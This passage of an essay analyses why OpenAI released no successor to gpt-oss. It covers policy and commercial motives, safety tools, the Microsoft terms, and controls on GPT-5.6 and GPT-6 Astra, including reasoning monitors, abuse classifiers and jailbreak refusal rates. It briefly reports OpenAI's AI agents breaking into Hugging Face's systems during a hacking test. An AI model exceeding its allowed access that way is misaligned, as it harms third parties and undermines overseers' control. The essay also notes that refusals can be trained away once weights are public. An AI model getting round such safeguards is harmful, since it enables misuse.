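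Other American companies tried to catch up with China's open models. Meta released a new open-weight model in August 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026)). Two months later, Meta's Muse Spark Open became the strongest American open model. Lambert thought that it and Beam, from the start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap with the Chinese models, and that American open models had gone from "largely irrelevant" at the cutting edge to "behind but relevant".

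When it launched gpt-oss, OpenAI argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes global standards. By that argument, the case for another American open model was stronger in 2026 than in 2025, yet Meta and Reflection acted on it and OpenAI apparently did not. This counts against the idea that rivalry with China alone was enough to make OpenAI publish weights. It fits better with a political motive that one well-timed launch could satisfy.

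The commercial explanation is somewhat more plausible. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 29% used only open models, 21% only closed ones and 50% both. If half of all developers use both, an open model can bring customers to a company that also sells closed ones, as Rowan Curran and Greg Brockman suggested in 2025. But a company that wanted to keep those developers would have reason to update its open model.

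### What OpenAI published next

OpenAI's next open release was gpt-oss-safeguard, on 29 October 2025. It consists of two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that judge whether a text breaks a policy. The user supplies both, and the model reasons about them before classifying the text. A website can therefore change its rules by rewriting the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to be retrained because it infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

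OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a review site could use the free tool to screen out fake reviews. In 2019 the company had warned of the same abuse by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Its larger limitation is that someone who wants to misuse an open model on a private machine will not install it. The tool can still help people who host gpt-oss for the public by replacing part of the protection that OpenAI runs on its own servers.

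In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. It wrote in the announcement, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), that it had released open weights "to democratize access to powerful AI and support broad innovation". In 2025, it had given customers' requests or geopolitics as the main reason, depending on the audience.

Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, followed in April 2026. OpenAI made it by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that labels each fragment of text, for instance as a name, an address or a password. On a standard test, 94% of what it marked was personal information, and it found 98% of the personal information present. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version itself. The model can run on a laptop, so a firm can remove private details from a document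 before sending it anywhere, including to a closed model.

These releases are useful, but none replaces gpt-oss. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page still presented the two gpt-oss models as its new open-weight language models. That spring, users on OpenAI's developer forum asked for a "GPT-OSS-2", and one requested the weights of GPT-4o, which the company had withdrawn in February (*Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*). Between July and early November, OpenAI announced seven new models or model families, from GPT-5.6 to an image generator, and none had open weights.

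### Microsoft's new terms

On 28 October 2025, the day before gpt-oss-safeguard came out, OpenAI (2025) published the main points of a new agreement with Microsoft. One of them was that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria".

The word "now" suggests that the earlier agreement had restricted such releases or left it unclear whether OpenAI could make them. OpenAI had released gpt-oss twelve weeks earlier, so Microsoft had presumably agreed to it or could not stop it. Microsoft is unlikely to have objected seriously, since its cloud service, Azure, offered the models at launch.

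OpenAI did not say what the criteria were. They could set a maximum or a minimum level of capability, but a maximum makes more commercial sense. Under the same agreement, Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, so a very strong one would have made that exclusivity much less valuable. If the criteria do set a maximum, OpenAI had a contractual reason, unrelated to safety, to keep its best models closed.

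Microsoft later gave up much of this exclusivity in an amended agreement, which made its licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and let OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud. Microsoft then had less reason to object to open weights, though it still had some, because it received a share of OpenAI's revenue and was a major shareholder, with about 27% of the company in October 2025. OpenAI did not release a general open model in the months after the change, so Microsoft was probably not the main obstacle to one.

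### Tighter control of the strongest models

Access to OpenAI's best models, by contrast, became more restricted. For several weeks after OpenAI finished GPT-5.6, only a small group of partners vetted by the US government could use it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the model, whose abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had attracted the government's attention. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. The public got access on 9 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

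A year earlier, the same administration had written that the choice between open and closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer". Now it helped decide when people could use a closed model. An official worried about what a model can do on OpenAI's servers would have more reason to worry about the release of its weights, because OpenAI could not recall them afterward.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, caused more concern. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it.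 A year before, the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss had failed to break into any of five simple practice networks.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, partly because of an incident that summer. During a hacking test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that distributes gpt-oss. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make the training systems more secure.

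According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves 8.5% that succeed. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − 0.915^k,

which is about 59% after ten attempts and 83% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone. It also runs classifiers that look for abuse, applies stricter rules to risky accounts and monitors the model's reasoning so that it can stop unauthorised actions. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

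OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with these protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). All of them except the refusals run on OpenAI's servers, and an attacker with the weights could train the model to stop refusing, so OpenAI could hardly publish Astra's weights without abandoning its own policy.

### A narrow space for open models

The same policy may help to explain why gpt-oss has had no successor. Let R be the ability of the best open model from a rival, and F the level at which OpenAI's policy rules out publishing weights. A new open model of ability q would impress developers and stay within the policy only if

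R < q < F.

In August 2025 gpt-oss fitted roughly into this space. Since then rivals have raised R, while F has stayed about where it was. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, so open models may have matched that model around the end of June, a few weeks before Kimi K3 came out. By the same estimate, an open model could match Astra in January 2027. These dates are rough because Mozilla measured the length of tasks that models can complete, not their hacking skill. But if R has passed F, OpenAI can no longer publish a model that beats the best open ones and stays below High.

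This explanation is incomplete. A small, efficient model can be popular without being the best, as Qwen3.8-27B was, and OpenAI could probably have built an improved gpt-oss-20b that stayed below High. It apparently did not, which suggests that the company saw less to gain from open models than in 2025, or had more profitable uses for its researchers and chips.

With gpt-oss, OpenAI reversed its practice since 2020 of offering capable general-purpose language models only through its own servers. So far it has done this once, with a model less capable than its best. It is a stretch to call the release a reversal of the 2019 policy. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, but when it published that version in November 2019, it was the most capable language model the company had announced. Gpt-oss was about as good as o4-mini and came out days before GPT-5, so in this respect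 OpenAI was more open at the end of 2019 than in 2025.

OpenAI still releases its closed models in stages, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019. It gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners before the public, and it gave a few testers access to Astra's hacking abilities before a wider group of defenders. Because these models run on OpenAI's own servers, it can reverse a step that goes badly, which it could not do once it had published GPT-2's weights.
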